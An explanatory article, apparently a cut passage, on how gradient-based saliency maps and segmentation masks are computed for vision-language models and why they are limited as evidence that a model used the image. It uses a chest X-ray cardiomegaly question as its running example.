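# Saliency and segmentation maps as explanations of vision-language models: their use for inspection and their limits for deployment decisions

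## What an explanation map shows and what a deployment decision needs

A vision-language model takes an image and text and produces text, such as an answer to a question about the image. The answer does not show which parts of the image it was based on, so developers often add an explanation map, a coloured overlay that is supposed to show which regions mattered. One common kind is the saliency map, which scores each pixel or patch by its importance to the output and shows high scores in warm colours. Another kind uses a segmentation mask, a set of pixels that belong to one object or anatomical structure, such as the left lung.

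People use these maps to check a model's work. Some would also like to rely on them when deciding whether to accept an answer or deploy the model. Researchers disagree about how well a map can support these decisions, partly because viewers can read quite different claims into the same map.

A vision-language model is shown a chest X-ray and asked "Is the heart enlarged?" It answers "yes", and a map highlights the heart. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) start from almost exactly this case in *Attention Without Grounding*. They observe that highlighting on the heart's outline feels reassuring but is not evidence that the outline drove the answer.

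### How the model gets from pixels to "yes"

*Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) describes a typical vision-language model as having three parts. An encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a connector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the answer.

MedGemma, an open medical model that Google Research and Google DeepMind introduced in the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), illustrates these steps. It resizes each image to 896 by 896 pixels. Its architecture follows that of Gemma 3, Google's general-purpose model, for which *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the following figures. The encoder divides the image into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes one vector per patch. The model then averages neighbouring vectors to reduce the grid to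 16 by 16. The resulting 256 vectors are the visual tokens. Each represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a large heart covers perhaps a few dozen of them. The connector, here a single linear projection, converts the visual tokens to the width of the language model's vectors, and they join the question's tokens in one sequence.

The language model uses that sequence to compute a score for every text token (a word or a piece of one) in its vocabulary. It turns the scores into probabilities, chooses a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Each new token therefore depends on the visual tokens and all the text so far. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) writes this dependence as a conditional probability distribution. For chest X-ray questions, the prompt in the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) requires the model to end with "Final Answer: yes" or "Final Answer: no". The model may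 write several sentences before that line, and the final yes or no then depends on those sentences too.

The answer margin is the score of the given answer minus the score of its rival, measured at the position of the final word. If "yes" scores 3 and "no" scores 1, the margin is 2, which makes "yes" about seven times as probable as "no". Many of the tests that researchers apply to maps measure how this margin changes.

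Any map is harder to interpret than it looks, because the encoder exchanges information among all the patches and the language model then mixes the tokens further. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026), in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models*, warn that image information can pass into the text tokens and that a visual token can lose its tie to the patch it started from. A highlighted square over the heart on an X-ray therefore marks where a token began, but the token may no longer represent only that patch. The question is also an input, and an overlay on the X-ray cannot show how much its wording contributed to the answer.

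### Four claims in one glow

Radiologists judge heart size by the cardiothoracic ratio, which *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) defines as the greatest horizontal width of the heart divided by the greatest horizontal width of the chest. They measure it on a posteroanterior X-ray, taken with the beam passing from back to front. *Deep Learning Models for Calculation of Cardiothoracic Ratio from Chest Radiographs* (2021) shows one chest with a ratio of 0.39 and no cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and another with a ratio of 0.57 and cardiomegaly. The evidence for cardiomegaly is therefore the heart's width relative to the distance between the inner edges of the ribs, and a saliency map that highlights only the heart marks the region for just one of these two measurements.

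A viewer who sees that glow may come away believing any of the following:

1. The highlighted region contains the heart.
2. The answer score is locally sensitive to the region, so that a very small change there would move the score.
3. Removing the evidence there would change the answer.
4. Across cases of this kind, the answer follows the evidence at a known rate.

The heart's presence in the highlighted region is a fact about the image, which anyone can check against a segmentation mask of the heart without running the vision-language model. This check is also easy to pass, because hearts sit in much the same place on most frontal chest X-rays. A fixed blob painted in the lower middle of every image would usually overlap the heart.

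Gradient-based maps measure a model's local sensitivity, which is the rate at which the score changes with small changes to the input or an internal feature. Grad-CAM, the best-known method, weights a layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the output score. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* that local sensitivity is not necessarily causal contribution. Suppose the score for "yes" rises as the heart widens, then levels off once the heart is plainly large. On an X-ray with a huge heart, the gradient is close to zero, although the heart's width is the whole reason for the answer. Conversely, the score can be sensitive to a faint texture even if removing that texture completely would not change the answer.

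An attention map shows the attention weights from text tokens to image tokens inside the model. Agarwal (2025) argues in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* that such weights show where signals travel, but not whether they determined the model's output.

Finding out whether the answer would change without the evidence requires removing the evidence. A simple method is an occlusion test, which covers a region and measures how the answer or its margin changes. Sadanandan and Behzadan do this patch by patch, filling each of the 256 squares in turn with a uniform grey and recording the shift in the margin, which takes 256 extra runs of the model per X-ray. But the model may react to the grey patch itself, because an X-ray with the heart greyed out looks different from an X-ray of a normal heart. A counterfactual edit aims to avoid this by changing the image so that the queried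 evidence is gone while the rest looks the same. In the running example, the edit would shrink the heart to a normal width, which is much harder than covering it with grey.

Any edit leaves artifacts, so a careful test adds a control edit of the same size and method that doesn't alter the evidence. *When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) subtracts the drop in margin under a control mask from the drop under the evidence mask, to separate a response to the evidence from a response to masking in general. Suppose the margin for "yes" is 2 on the original X-ray, −1 after the heart is shrunk, and 1.5 after an equal edit elsewhere in the chest. The evidence edit lowers the margin by 3 and changes the answer to "no". The control edit lowers it by 0.5, so the remaining 2.5 is attributed to the heart's size. If the margin had started at 6, the same drop of 3 would have left the answer at "yes", so a test that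 counts changed answers and a test that measures margins can give different results for the same image.

A model shows evidential use when its answer depends on the image content that supports it and changes when that content changes. *Evidence-RL* (2026) reserves "grounding" for much the same property and notes that a correct answer does not establish it, since the model may have relied on the image or on language patterns.

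A model that does not use the evidence usually relies on a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the right answer in the data but is not evidence for it. *Generalization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that pacemakers were closely tied to cardiomegaly in both of the image classifiers it examined. A pacemaker is a clue to the patient's history but not to the width of the heart. This shortcut is also hard for a map to expose, because the leads run down into the heart and a coarse highlight would cover both lead and heart muscle. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) discusses other shortcuts: chest drains, which correlate with a collapsed lung because they treat it; noise typical of one make of scanner; and an "R" marker in the corner of the film.

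Some shortcuts are in the question rather than the image. Gurram (2026) observes in *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* that in medical models' training data, a question that names a finding is strong statistical evidence that the finding is present. A model can therefore answer "yes" to "Is the heart enlarged?" based on the question alone.

A successful counterfactual edit on one X-ray settles the matter for that X-ray, more or less. The known rate is a claim about many. Gurram's measure for it is the Evidence Sensitivity Gap:

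ESG = P(absent or refer | evidence erased) − P(absent or refer | control edit)

The gap is how much more often the model denies the finding or refers the case after the evidence is erased than after an equal edit that leaves the evidence intact. If a model denies or refers 80 of 100 X-rays after erasure and 15 of 100 after the control edit, the gap is 0.65. The gap is zero for a model that always answers "yes" or always refers, and zero in expectation for one that ignores the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) test image use differently. They keep the question fixed and swap in another patient's X-ray with the opposite label.

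Ordinary accuracy cannot replace the failure rate on the edit test. If every heart in a test set is enlarged, a model that always answers "yes" is always right. A few successes are not enough to establish a low failure rate either. If a model passes the edit test on 20 X-rays out of 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that bound to 1 per cent takes about 300 passes without a failure. The rate also applies only to the kind of cases tested, so a rate measured on upright patients with one hospital's scanner is weak evidence about bedside X-rays from another hospital.

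### A good map of a bad reason

A map is plausible if it matches what a person expects to see highlighted, and faithful if it matches what drives the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue for keeping the two apart. Their essay concerns language models, but its argument also applies to maps. People cannot judge faithfulness by looking, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. A radiologist who approves of a map that highlights the heart has judged its plausibility, and *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that such judgments depend on the user's own knowledge and biases.

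A map can be plausible or faithful without being both. A map that highlights the heart when the answer came from the question is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case when the stakes are high, because the viewer trusts a reason that played no part in the answer. A map that highlights a pacemaker's battery below the collarbone is implausible, but if the pacemaker did produce the "yes", the map is faithful and very useful to whoever has to fix the model.

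Whether a map is faithful to the model is a separate question from whether the model uses the relevant evidence. If a model relies on shortcuts, a perfectly faithful map will show those shortcuts. A model that reads the heart's width correctly can still have a map that doesn't show this.

There is less agreement on how to establish faithfulness than its definition suggests. Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a set of claims about which inputs matter, which can be tested by erasing those inputs. They want faithfulness graded by degree, because any explanation simplifies and so will fail in some cases. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers do not observe the model's decision process directly, and the indirect tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

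### Accepting an answer and deploying a system

A clinician with one X-ray, one answer and perhaps one map has to decide whether to accept the answer or refer the case to a person. Withholding an answer is called abstention, and some systems can do it themselves. The models in Gurram's tests can report the finding as present or absent, refer the case, or ask for a usable image. Nobody knows the true state of the heart when the clinician decides, so it would help to know the probability that this particular answer is wrong. A map is useful for this decision only if answers with similar maps are wrong more or less often than other answers.

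A hospital deciding whether to deploy the model must choose before the patients arrive, and its choice covers thousands of answers that nobody has seen yet. One well-supported "yes" is very little evidence of how well the model will perform on them, but the hospital can test the model on X-rays whose labels it knows. Even a model with excellent accuracy will misjudge some hearts, so its accuracy does not guarantee that the answer in front of a clinician is correct.

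Inspection can begin with any of the four claims. A developer who sees that the map highlights the pacemaker has something to investigate, whether the map recorded a gradient or only an attention weight. If the investigation finds nothing, the developer has lost an afternoon. A deployment decision needs the known rate, because only the rate covers answers the model has not yet given.

People who accept all of this still disagree about what maps are for. Those who defend maps as inspection tools, including Eshghi and colleagues, hold that a heatmap is an incomplete explanation but a compact and readable one, which helps people spot a model that relies on the background. Sceptics hold that no map can certify that a model used the evidence. Sadanandan and Behzadan reach a narrower conclusion, that looking at the heatmaps they audited is not a reliable test of grounding. Others argue that maps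 can be built to be faithful. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to build such maps by masking named structures, such as the heart's silhouette, and highlighting the one whose loss most lowers the probability of the model's answer. A fourth group, which includes Gurram and Lotfinia and colleagues, would test the model itself by changing the image and counting how often the answer changes to match.

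## How gradient-based maps are computed for vision-language models

A gradient-based map starts from one number, the target. For the question about the enlarged heart, the target could be the score of "yes" or the answer margin. A backward pass through the model, as in training, then gives the rate at which the target changes with each pixel or internal feature. The methods differ in which rates they use and how they combine them into a map.

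The choice of target affects the map. Some image features raise the scores of "yes" and "no" together, and a map of the "yes" score alone will highlight them. The gradient of the margin is the "yes" gradient minus the "no" gradient, so shared features cancel out. Eshghi and colleagues describe Finer-CAM, a method for image classifiers that uses a similar comparison to explain why a model scored one class above another that resembles it.

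### Input gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest map colours each pixel by its gradient. If y is the target score and x_i is the value of pixel i, the map shows the size of

g_i = ∂y/∂x_i

Computing an input-gradient map takes one forward pass and one backward pass, but the result is usually speckled. In *GLIMPSE*, Shen (2025) attributes the speckle to gradients that fluctuate strongly from layer to layer in deep networks. Even a finely detailed map may not distinguish one class from another. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which Guided Backpropagation, a refined input-gradient method, produces indistinguishable maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer".

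Input gradients also fail when the score has levelled off, as it might for a very large heart. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, addresses this by averaging the gradient along a path. The path runs from a baseline image x′, often plain black, to the real image x:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂y/∂x_i at the image x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

A hypothetical model takes only the cardiothoracic ratio as input. Its score for "yes" rises steadily from 0 to 2 as the ratio goes from 0.40 to 0.60, then stays at 2. For a patient with a ratio of 0.70, the plain gradient is 0. On the path from a baseline of 0.40 to 0.70, the gradient is 10 for two-thirds of the way and 0 for the rest, so its average is about 6.7. Multiplying this average by the distance of 0.30 gives 2, which is the whole rise in the score. When the input is an image with many pixels, the pixels' values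 also add up to the difference between the score of the real image and the score of the baseline.

The baseline affects the result. A pixel that equals the baseline gets a value of zero, however much the model relies on it. Lungs are dark on an X-ray, so a black baseline gives values near zero to the lung beside the heart, even though the border between the two determines the heart's measured width. The path also passes through dim, unnatural images on which the model may behave oddly.

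Integrated gradients requires a separate backward pass for each step along the path. *DEX-AR* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2026) reports that on LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, integrated gradients took 8.2 seconds per image and Grad-CAM took 0.66 seconds.

### Grad-CAM and its averaging step

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers in which each position corresponds to a region of the image. The numbers are high where the filter's pattern occurs. A layer's feature maps are called its channels.

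An earlier method, Class Activation Mapping or CAM, worked only for networks that average each feature map to one number and compute the class score as a weighted sum of those averages. CAM used the learned weights to add up the feature maps. Grad-CAM replaces them with gradients, so it needs no special architecture and no retraining. For channel k with feature map A_k on a grid of Z positions, the channel's weight is

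a_k = (1/Z) × Σ over positions of ∂y/∂A_k

and the map is

map = ReLU(Σ_k a_k A_k)

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The map therefore shows what counts towards the chosen answer and leaves out what counts against it.

Any differentiable score can serve as y. Selvaraju and colleagues applied the method to a model that answered questions by choosing from about 1,000 fixed answers. For a picture of a fire hydrant and a question about its colour, the map for "red" covered the red lower part, the map for "yellow" covered the yellow cap, and the map for "yellow and red" covered the whole hydrant. A developer can thus draw a map for an answer the model did not give, such as "no" when the model answered "yes".

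In the networks for which CAM was built, the gradient is the same at every position in a channel, so averaging it over positions does no harm. In other networks, averaging can move importance to the wrong place. A two-by-two grid of positions with two channels shows this. Each cell under a channel gives the activation and then the gradient.

| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Grad-CAM | Activation × gradient |
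|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4, 0 | 0, 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Top right | 0, 0.8 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0, 0.8 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0, 0 | 2, 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

The weight of channel 1 is (0.8 + 0.8)/4 = 0.4, and the weight of channel 2 is 1.2/4 = 0.3. Grad-CAM therefore gives 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 at the top left and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 at the bottom right.

Suppose the score is linear in these features, with no constant term. It then equals the sum of each activation times its own gradient, which is 2 × 1.2 = 2.4. Setting the bottom right to zero reduces the score to 0. Setting the top left to zero leaves it at 2.4, so the Grad-CAM map is brightest at a position that contributes nothing to the score.

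The averaging causes the error. Channel 1 is active only at the top left, but the score is sensitive to it only at the top right and bottom left. Averaging over positions assigns the top left a sensitivity that exists only at the other two.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose a method that skips the average. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and adds up the channels:

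map = Σ_k (∂y/∂A_k × A_k), position by position

In the example, this gives 0 at top left and 2.4 at bottom right, which matches the effect of removing each position. The match is exact only because the score is linear. If the score curves or levels off between the current activation and zero, the product is an approximation and can be badly wrong.

Draelos and Carin also asked crowd workers to compare the two kinds of map. For most classes, the workers judged the Grad-CAM maps to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the relevant object. The error may partly explain these judgments, since averaging can spread a highlight over parts of an object that the model did not use.

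### Adapting Grad-CAM to transformers

The image encoder of a modern vision-language model is usually a vision transformer, which has no convolutional feature maps. It passes the patch vectors, called tokens, through a stack of similar layers. In each layer, several attention heads compute attention matrices in parallel. Entry (i, j) of a head's matrix is the weight given to token j when the head updates token i. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

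To use Grad-CAM, a developer has to decide what stands in for the feature maps. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, list six candidates in each layer:

- the token vectors after the normalization step before attention
- the attention matrices
- the outputs of the separate heads
- the token vectors after the normalization step before the feed-forward network
- the output of that network
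- the final output of the layer

For token vectors, each of the vector's dimensions usually plays the part of a channel. For attention matrices, each head does.

The map also depends on the depth of the layer. Early layers have mixed information between patches less, so they preserve location better, but concepts such as "heart" are less developed in them.

Many vision transformers also include a class token, an extra token that represents no image patch and collects information for the final prediction. The developer can average gradients over the patch tokens or take the gradient at the class token alone. A standard classifier uses only the class token from the last layer's output to make its prediction, so the gradients at the other tokens in that output are exactly zero, and a map based on them is blank.

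The last step turns the list of token scores into a map. The developer drops the class token's score and arranges the rest row by row in patch order. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives a grid of H/P rows and W/P columns. In MedGemma, a map drawn from the pooled visual tokens is four times coarser in each direction than one drawn inside the encoder. Arranging the scores this way restores each token's original position but cannot undo the mixing of information between tokens.

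Wall and colleagues ran these alternatives on one photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier, which the model had classified correctly. Some maps concentrated on the dog, some highlighted its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more convincing maps than the last one. The model was a standard vision transformer with 12 layers, so combining each layer with six candidates and two ways of weighting gradients already gives 144 maps of the same prediction. An author who tries a few and prints the most convincing one may not intend to mislead, but the reader cannot tell how the map was chosen.

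Wall and colleagues also audited how researchers report these choices. They screened about 550 papers from 2021 onwards and found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a transformer, 54 of them to vision-language models. Of the 175, 101 cited only Grad-CAM or other methods for convolutional networks, 17 cited only a public code library, and 13 cited no earlier work on Grad-CAM. Another 18 cited a paper that justified an adaptation but did not state that they had used it. Only 26 gave their own justification or named the adaptation they had followed, and those 26 papers used 13 distinct methods.

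The sample covers two conference archives and one journal, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Most of these categories also record what a paper cited, and released code could still show which layer it used. But for a transformer, "we used Grad-CAM" is not enough to identify the map. A reader also needs to know the target, the layer, which numbers served as feature maps, how tokens and heads were handled, and how the result was mapped back to the image grid. These details matter most for the 23 papers that used the map inside a larger system, for example to produce segmentation masks, because an unstated choice there also changes the system's output.

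### Gradient-weighted attention

Several methods combine the attention weights from text tokens to visual tokens with gradients, because the weights alone do not show what determined the answer. One method treats each head as a Grad-CAM channel. For a chosen word, the developer averages the gradient of the score over all image positions in a head, multiplies that head's attention weights by the average, and sums the results across heads. This method keeps the averaging step that failed in the two-by-two example.

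Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, multiply position by position instead. If A is a head's attention matrix and ∇A is the gradient of the target with respect to it, each layer gives the matrix

Ā = average over heads of ReLU(∇A × A)

Suppose the position that produces "yes" attends to one patch with weight 0.5 and gradient 0.2, and to another with weight 0.1 and gradient 2. Multiplying attention by gradient gives 0.1 and 0.2, so the patch with less attention receives more relevance.

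The method then follows information through the layers. A matrix R records how relevant every token is to every other token. As *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, a 2023 survey, describes the starting point, relevance within a modality begins at one and relevance between image and text begins at zero. In practice the matrix for each modality starts as the identity, with every token relevant only to itself. For a single sequence, the update at each layer is

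R ← R + Ā R

The product Ā R accounts for indirect attention. If a token at the heart's edge attends to a token at the ribs with a weight of 0.5 in an early layer, and the answer's position later attends to the heart's edge with a weight of 0.2, the product adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 to the relevance of the ribs. This indirect relevance matters in the running example because the evidence for an enlarged heart includes the width of the chest. The final map is the row of R for the answer's position, restricted to the visual tokens.

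Small errors also build up over many layers. Shen tried the method on a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and compared its maps with the regions people marked as useful for answering the same questions. Using only the last 12 layers instead of all of them changed the rank correlation from −0.153 to 0.171. These figures measure only plausibility.

### Grad-ECLIP and the match between image and text

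CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, and LLaVA-1.5 also uses its image encoder. The encoder summarizes the image in a class token, and the score S measures the similarity between the resulting image vector and a text vector. A gradient map taken at the last layer is blank because the final patch tokens do not enter the score and so have no gradient. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore look one step earlier, at the attention operation that passes information from the patches to the class token.

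In that operation the class token issues a query vector q, every patch i offers a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i, and the match between q and k_i determines how much of v_i the class token takes in. The output o is a weighted sum of the values. Zhao and colleagues treat the score as roughly linear in o, with the gradient as its slope, and then split the sum into the share that came from each patch:

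H_i = ReLU(Σ_c w_c λ_i v_ic)

Here w_c is ∂S/∂o_c, the importance of channel c. λ_i is the spatial weight of patch i, and v_ic is channel c of that patch's value vector.

A strict derivation would set λ_i to the model's own attention weight. Zhao and colleagues found that these weights concentrate on very few patches, so they instead use the raw matches between q and k_i, rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. The rescaled weights show more of the object, but they also give visible weight to patches that the class token barely attended to, and the shares no longer add up to the linear estimate of the score. Both effects make the map less accurate as an account of the computation.

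One example is a chest X-ray with a description of an opacity, a pale area in the lung. For the original CLIP, the map covers the whole lobe, and the words marked as important are "defined" and "lobe". For a version trained further on chest X-rays, the map marks the abnormal area. A developer could use this comparison to check whether the further training had the intended effect.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-ECLIP does not apply directly to models that add attention layers to combine image and text. The method also explains a score for how well an image matches a text, so if a language model goes on to write "yes", a map of how well an X-ray matches the phrase "enlarged heart" cannot show whether the language model used that match.

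### One map for every word

Each word of a generated answer is a separate target, so "The heart is enlarged" gives at least four maps. The map for "enlarged" may also highlight regions relevant to the earlier words, because those words are part of the model's input when it generates "enlarged".

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, show this with a caption that mentions a plate and then a fork. An ordinary map for "fork" lights up the plate too. Their method needs no backward pass. It takes the vectors F of the visual tokens at the end of the language model and the vector w_t with which the output layer scores word t, and computes a raw map

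A_t = ReLU(F w_t)

It does the same for every word in the prompt and every earlier word in the answer. It then averages those context maps, giving more weight to words that are closely related to t, and subtracts the average E:

refined map = ReLU(D(A_t − sE))

The scale s is the number that gives the least-squares fit of sE to A_t. The filter D removes isolated specks. If the raw map for "fork" is 4, 3 and 0 on three squares and the context map is 4, 0 and 0, then s is 1 and the difference is 0, 3 and 0. The subtraction removes the first square, which shows the plate, and leaves the second, which shows the fork.

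Subtraction gives a clean map when the words name different objects. It is riskier for "Is the heart enlarged?", because the question already contains the word "heart". If the map for "heart" covers the heart, the method may subtract that region from the map for "yes", although the heart is part of the evidence. The filter can also treat a real finding as noise if it occupies a single token, because it sorts the nine values in a three-by-three window of tokens and gives most weight to those near the middle of the order. On MedGemma's grid, such a window is 168 pixels wide.

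A standard language model computes the scores for the next word from the vector at the last position in the sequence, not from the final vectors at the image positions. The raw map F w_t therefore shows where the visual tokens have come to resemble the word "fork". This may be a good guide to the fork's location, but it does not measure what moved the score. Li and colleagues state that their own measures test plausibility rather than faithfulness, because altering the image can change the generated text, so the words no longer line up for comparison.

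### Merging the maps

Most readers want one map for the whole answer. A plain average of the individual words' maps would give "the" as much influence as "enlarged", so some methods weight the words.

Shen's method, GLIMPSE, builds on the relevance matrix of Chefer and colleagues. It runs one forward pass for the answer and one backward pass per generated word:

1. In each head, multiply the attention by its gradient position by position and keep the positive part, G = ReLU(∇A × A).
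2. Weight the heads. A head counts for more if its attention falls where the positive gradients are large, as measured by the sum of G divided by the sum of ReLU(∇A). A softmax turns these ratios into weights, and the weighted sum of the heads, with each row rescaled, is the layer's matrix M.
3. Give each layer a weight α, proportional to the total size of its gradients times a factor that grows exponentially with depth.
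4. Pass relevance through the layers with R ← R + (I + αM)R, where I is the identity matrix.
5. Give each word t a weight β_t, proportional to p_t × a_t. Here p_t is the probability that the model gave the word, and a_t is the word's average relevance to the prompt.
6. Add up the image rows of the words: final map = Σ_t β_t R(t, image).

Shen built the preference for late layers into the method as an assumption. Removing it lowered the rank correlation with human attention from 0.250 to −0.167.

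Weighting by probability can also make errors harder to see. Shen describes an answer about a table of dishes in which the model wrongly mentions noodles. The map for "noodles" highlights a region with nothing like noodles in it. Because the model gave the word a low probability, GLIMPSE reduces its influence on the merged map. The merged map looks more sensible as a result, but someone looking for errors would want to see the map for that word. The same applies to a low-probability "yes" at the end of a medical answer. Shen's method can produce both kinds of map, and in these cases the single-word map is the one to inspect.

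### Words from the image and words from the text

A model may write "fork" after "knife and" because it detected a fork in the image or because the phrase is common. DEX-AR, a method by Bousselham and colleagues, is designed to distinguish these cases by comparing gradients.

For each generated word t and each layer l, it applies the model's output layer to the unfinished vector at the last position, which gives an early score for the word. It then computes the gradient of that score with respect to the layer's attention weights. For each head h, it takes the largest gradient on any visual token, S_img, and the largest on any text token, S_text. The head's weight is

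w = ReLU(S_img − S_text)

and the map for the word is the weighted sum over all layers and heads:

E_t = Σ_l Σ_h w × (gradient on the visual tokens)

A second weight applies to the word as a whole. It compares the largest image gradient in any layer or head with the largest text gradient:

δ_t = ReLU(max S_img − max S_text)

The merged map is the weighted sum Σ_t δ_t E_t, with each E_t first rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. If "heart" has a largest image gradient of 0.9 and a largest text gradient of 0.4, its weight δ_t is 0.5. If the corresponding values for the final "yes" are 0.3 and 0.8, its weight is 0 and it adds nothing to the merged map.

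Bousselham and colleagues tested this weighting on LLaVA-1.5 with fixed-form answers such as "I see a dog as well as a cat". They counted the object names as visual words and the connecting phrases as filler. The share of the explanation that fell on the intended words rose from 45 per cent without weighting to 95 per cent with both weights. With only the weight on whole words, it was 92.5 per cent.

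This is good evidence that the method can separate nouns from fixed connecting phrases. It is weaker evidence that the method can tell whether the model detected a fork or guessed that one was there, because every object name was counted as visual by definition. Testing whether the method can identify when a medical model writes "enlarged" out of habit would require comparing cases where the model writes the same word for different reasons.

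A large text gradient is also ambiguous because, as Esmaeilkhani and Latecki warn, image information can pass into the text tokens. If the model measures the heart, writes "the cardiac silhouette is wide", and then uses that sentence to produce "yes", the "yes" depends on the image through the text. DEX-AR counts only the direct reading of visual tokens from the last position, so it would attribute this "yes" to the text. GLIMPSE's relevance matrix can trace the indirect route back to the image, but it does so by adding up estimates from many layers.

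The methods also treat small words such as "is" differently. Li and colleagues count any highlight for such a word as an error, since nothing in the image corresponds to it. Shen keeps these words in the merged map, arguing that they are decisive in generating text and often produce meaningful maps. A blank map for "is" is right if the goal is to locate objects, but whether it is right for explaining the model's output is an open question, because in "the heart is enlarged" the choice of "is" over "is not" may depend on the X-ray.

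### Rescaling, smoothing and colour

The numbers still need colours, and the usual first step is to stretch them to the range from 0 to 1:

displayed value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Stretching a map removes all information about its overall strength. A map with values between 0.001 and 0.003 shows the same bright red peak as one with values between 0.1 and 0.3, so an X-ray that barely affected the answer can produce as vivid a picture as one that determined it. Stretching can also hide changes in the map when someone scrambles the model's weights, which randomization checks are meant to detect. DEX-AR stretches each word's map before merging them and then stretches the merged map, so only the word weights δ_t preserve any difference in strength between words.

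Enlarging the map can make it look more detailed than it is. Drawing each visual token's value as a flat square keeps the coarseness visible. Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring values into smooth contours, which may seem to follow the edge of the heart even though the method computed only one value per token.

Shen suggests a light blur for appearance and reports that removing punctuation gives more concentrated maps. Another suggestion is to add an instruction telling the model to locate the important regions before it answers. This changes the prompt, so the map explains the model's response to a different input from the one a user would send.

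A colour scale that runs from blue to red shows the highest value in red, however small it is. Many displays also make low values transparent, which hides how widely a weak signal is spread. The map doesn't show evidence against the answer, because ReLU has already removed it. A developer can avoid much of this by using one colour scale for a whole set of X-rays, printing the largest raw value beside each map, and placing the map for "no" next to the map for "yes".

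## How segmentation is used to explain an answer

A segmentation mask avoids some of the problems of a gradient map because it has sharp edges, usually comes with a name such as "cardiac silhouette", and needs no colour scale. But different procedures can produce the same picture, such as an X-ray with the heart outlined in red. A separate program may have found the heart, or the vision-language model may have supplied the outline as part of its reply. Or a developer may have hidden one region after another and outlined the one that affected the answer most when hidden. Only this last procedure measures how the answer depends on the image.

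### Outlines from a separate segmenter

SAM (Segment Anything) is a general-purpose segmentation model, and MedSAM is a medical counterpart that outlines the object inside a given box. BiomedParse, another medical segmenter, accepts names such as "lung" or "nodule" from a fixed vocabulary. To illustrate an answer about the heart, a developer gives one of these programs the X-ray and a box or a name, then lays the resulting mask over the image.

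The vision-language model plays no part in drawing the outline, which would stay the same even if the model answered at random. The mask can still help check the answer, because a program can measure the cardiothoracic ratio from masks of the heart and chest. This checks whether "yes" is correct but doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

An outline is also weaker evidence about the patient than it looks. In *Harnessing Medical Visual-Language Models with Agentic Evidence Management*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that calls segmenters before answering. In its instructions, they warn that BiomedParse almost never returns an empty mask. BiomedParse maps an unfamiliar phrase to the nearest term in its vocabulary, often the name of the whole organ. An outline labelled "nodule" therefore shows only that the program segmented something, and the patient may not have a nodule.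 They also instruct the system not to segment any target whose mask would look the same whichever answer is correct. This excludes lung outlines for most questions about lung disease, because the lungs would be outlined whether or not the patient had the disease.

Some methods mix a segmenter's output into a saliency map. Eshghi and colleagues describe one, S2C, which uses SAM's object boundaries to train an image classifier, and they list "mixed-source evidence" as an unsolved problem with such methods. When one of these maps follows the edge of the heart exactly, a viewer cannot tell whether the classifier relied on that edge or SAM supplied it.

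### Showing the mask to the model

A developer can also draw the mask on the image and give the result to the vision-language model as extra input. The mask can then affect the answer, and Huang and colleagues found that the effect depends on how the developer draws it.

The Mask-Evidence MedVQA benchmark has 2,494 multiple-choice questions: 128 about breast ultrasound, 1,166 about chest X-rays, 200 about polyps in endoscopy images and 1,000 about kidney CT scans. Each question comes with a correct mask from an existing dataset. GPT-5.5 wrote the questions from the mask and the diagnosis, and three reviewers checked a sample of 200. They judged by majority vote that 96 per cent of the sample were answerable from the image alone, agreed with the diagnosis and had a relevant mask. The chest X-ray masks outline the lungs of both sick and healthy patients, so the presence of a mask does not reveal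 the diagnosis.

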